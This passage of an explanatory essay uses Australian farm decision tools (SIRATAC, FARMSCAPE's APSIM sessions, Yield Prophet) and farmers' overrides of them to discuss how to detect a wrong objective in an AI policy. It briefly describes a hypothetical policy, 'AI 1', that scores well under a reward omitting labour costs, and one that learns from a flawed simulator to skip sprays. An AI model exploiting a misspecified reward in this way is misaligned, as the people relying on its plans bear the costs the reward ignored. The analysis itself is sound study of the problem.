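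By 2003, growers' caution again looked excessive. This does not prove that growers in 1988 should have accepted the dynamic thresholds, because the later experiments used different seasons and growing conditions, and much of the damage was artificial. According to Mississippi State University Extension's *Cotton Compensation and Economic Insecticide Applications*, recovery also varies with the timing and severity of the damage and with other stresses. A grower would find it very hard to learn the right answer from one field in one season.

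Any fault in the dynamic thresholds was therefore mainly a model error. Growers and researchers disagreed about how cotton responds to damage, which researchers could test in the field without deciding what growers ought to want. CSIRO also reports that its on-farm experiments gave growers the confidence to tolerate some early damage. Evidence about the crop's recovery should have made less difference if growers had objected to the aim of using less insecticide. Some growers may still have accepted the researchers' estimates but refused the option because they were unusually cautious about losing yield.

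The growers' doubts mattered for more than one setting. Researchers had planned to use SIRATAC's crop model to calculate the most profitable way to control insects. CRDC's *Economic Optimisation in SIRATAC* (1990) reports that increasing doubt about whether cotton recovers from early damage limited the model's usefulness for that calculation, and that the project turned to a new kind of decision support. If the simulated crop recovered too easily, skipping early sprays would appear to cost almost nothing, and a policy trained on that simulation would learn to skip them even with a perfect reward function.

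Siratac Ltd went into liquidation in mid-1989, and developers abandoned a new version of the system in early 1990. The collapse is weak evidence that the system had the wrong objective. According to CRDC, online management systems had clearly become a dead end by 1988. A group of users kept SIRATAC running for two more seasons after the company failed, and parts of it survived in CottonLOGIC.

### A simulator without recommendations

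The FARMSCAPE project began in 1992 with Australian farmers whose crops depend on unreliable rain. It used APSIM, a program that simulates crops and soil from local weather records. McCown, Carberry and colleagues, in *The FARMSCAPE approach to farming systems research*, describe how it worked:

1. The farmer, an adviser and the researchers agreed on a problem that mattered to the farmer.
2. They measured the water and nitrogen in the soil of one field and followed the crop there.
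3. They simulated the same crop and compared the result with what had happened.
4. If the farmer found the simulator believable, they met, often at the farmer's kitchen table, to ask "what if" questions. The simulator ran each plan through decades of local weather.
5. The farmer decided what to do, and the researchers later investigated what had changed.

Farmers were sceptical at first. A typical response was that the researchers could use the simulator, but "I can't see how it can help me". By comparing the simulator with their own fields, farmers could catch model errors before relying on it. They also helped make the simulated management rules realistic.

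Farmers who use a simulator to compare options supply the objective themselves. *Farming systems models*, by Carberry, Bange and colleagues, describes farmers near Jimbour in Queensland who compared five crop rotations over 100 simulated years. A rotation of cotton and wheat with a long fallow (a period without a crop) gave the highest average margin but the highest risk. A program that maximised average margin would have recommended it. The simulator showed the range of results for each rotation, so the farmers could decide how much risk to accept.

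A simulator can still leave out something important. In 2002 developers were working to add insects and diseases to APSIM, so a rotation that encouraged pests could look better than it was. Similarly, AI 1's eight applications scored well under a reward that ignored labour. Farmers taking part in the discussions could raise the pest problem themselves, but only if they thought of it.

### What changed on the farms

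One Jimbour grower, Jamie Grant, thought he had missed his chance to plant because the ground stayed wet until mid-October. The simulations accounted for the moisture in his soil and a seasonal climate index, and predicted that yields would keep rising with later planting until the end of October. He told an interviewer that this "changed our whole decision". His crop averaged more than 7.5 tonnes a hectare, though nobody knows what the field would have yielded under his original plan. The simulations changed his beliefs about late planting, but his aim was still a good crop.

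McCown, Hochman and Carberry (*In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management*) quote another farmer ten years after he took part. His neighbours were preparing to plant with 30 cm of moist soil, but he waited for at least 60 to 70 cm before planting sorghum, and more for cotton. He no longer needed the simulator to apply this rule. Several farmers found simpler ways to measure soil water after losing access to the simulator.

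Dalgliesh, Foale and McCown (2009), in *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers*, interviewed a sample of farmers and consultants ten years after the project began. What the interviewees had learned still guided their thinking and actions. Some still used APSIM, while others relied on rules of thumb about how much grain a given amount of water could produce. They also still found early simulations of crop rotations useful.

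The number of laboratory tests for nitrate deep in the soil grew rapidly during the project's first six years, which is evidence of a change in practice that does not depend on farmers' memories. But there was no comparison group, and other influences may have contributed. Dalgliesh and colleagues had helped run the project and conducted most of the interviews, so farmers may have felt some pressure to be positive. An independent interviewer did some of the project's other evaluations. McCown and colleagues report changes in farmers' goals as well as in their beliefs and actions, but their detailed example is about soil water.

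The meetings took too much of the researchers' time to offer widely. In *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers*, Hochman, van Rees and colleagues (2009) describe a less time-consuming replacement, an internet service called Yield Prophet that runs APSIM for a farmer's own field. BCG's *N budgeting to meet yield potential* explains that the service shows a range of possible yields with their probabilities. The farmer can also compare plans during the season.

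A study of Yield Prophet in four Australian states, summarised in ICT-AGRI-FOOD's *Computer Based Decision-making by Farmers and Advisors*, found that farmers used it mostly for nitrogen. Some found it very valuable, while others said it added only a little to their own experience. The researchers questioned whether farmers would keep paying for it if they used it for nitrogen alone. In interviews reported by the New South Wales agriculture department (NSW DPI, 2017), several advisers said decision support tools helped them challenge their own thinking, and some senior advisers used Yield Prophet to improve their yield estimates.

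CSIRO's *Maximising yields and minimising costs for Australian grain growers* puts the project's net present value (its total benefits minus costs, in today's money) at about A$26.1 million. CSIRO helped develop the service and commissioned or conducted the assessment, so the figure is not independent evidence. A financial estimate also can't show how many farmers changed a decision, or whether any found a wrong objective.

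The farmers had no recommended plan to approve or reject, so these evaluations are better evidence that they learned from the simulator than that they exposed errors in an objective.

### Finding the reason for an override

McCown, Hochman and Carberry describe a farmer's decision as:

**Decision = f(goals, beliefs about the action, beliefs about the environment)**

An override shows that a farmer's decision differs from the tool's, but the difference can come from any of these three inputs. Practical limits, such as a lack of time or machinery, can also keep farmers from following advice they agree with.

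Suppose several farmers apply more herbicide than a tool recommends. The table gives some invented explanations, each calling for a different response.

| Farmer's reason | Likely source of the disagreement | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Rain will weaken the spray." | Belief about the action | Trial results at both doses in wet seasons |
| "My field has more weeds than your plots." | Belief about the environment | Weed counts in the farmer's field |
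| "Survivors will seed next year's crop." | Goal | Whether the tool counts costs in later years |
| "I won't have time to spray again." | Practical limit or missing cost | Labour available later in the season |
| "I always use this dose." | Habit, or a reason the farmer hasn't put into words | Results of the usual dose and the recommended one |

A developer who recorded only the doses would see five identical overrides. Training the tool to imitate them would raise its recommended doses for all five farmers, including the one whose belief about rain might be false. The developer would also miss that the tool's objective left out next year's weeds. The tool would recommend more herbicide in general, including too much in fields where those weeds were not a problem.

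The direction of farmers' overrides can help show whether a tool has the wrong aim. If 20 farmers change a dose and 16 of them raise it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But a consistent pattern may come from a shared mistake. Many Danish farmers believed that higher doses made their income safer, but the trials did not support this. Farmers who talk to the same advisers and neighbours do not form their opinions independently, so counting more of them may only show how widespread a belief is.

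Someone also has to collect farmers' reasons for overriding a tool. SIRATAC's database stored insect counts and spray results, and a program alerted local staff when a spray worked badly. According to Larsen, staff used the accumulated data to refine some of the thresholds. Such records can expose model errors, but spray results don't show whether a grower objected to the tool's aim. For CRDC's *An investigation of SIRATAC's role in the Australian Cotton Industry* (1987), researchers did ask users, non-users and past users about their attitudes and expectations. They did the study because adoption seemed poor seven years after growers began using the system.

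Farmers' stated reasons also need testing, and the "what if" sessions suggest a way to do it. When a farmer rejects a policy's plan, developers could ask for an alternative, run both plans through the simulator and compare every result the farmer cares about. For example, a farmer might reject AI 1's eight applications and propose three, as in AI 3. The reward used to train AI 1 scores the two plans equally, so the farmer's preference would point to the labour cost missing from that reward.

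The same comparison could show that the farmer is wrong. If a Danish farmer's higher dose cost more and made income no steadier, the recommended dose would serve the farmer's own goal better. A farmer who still preferred the higher dose after seeing this might have another goal, such as a clean-looking field, and the developers could ask about that.

But a simulator cannot settle a disagreement about its own assumptions. If a cotton grower rejected a plan because crops don't recover from early damage, testing it in a model that assumes they do would only repeat the assumption. The researchers had to compare thresholds on real crops over three seasons, and later experiments still changed their advice.
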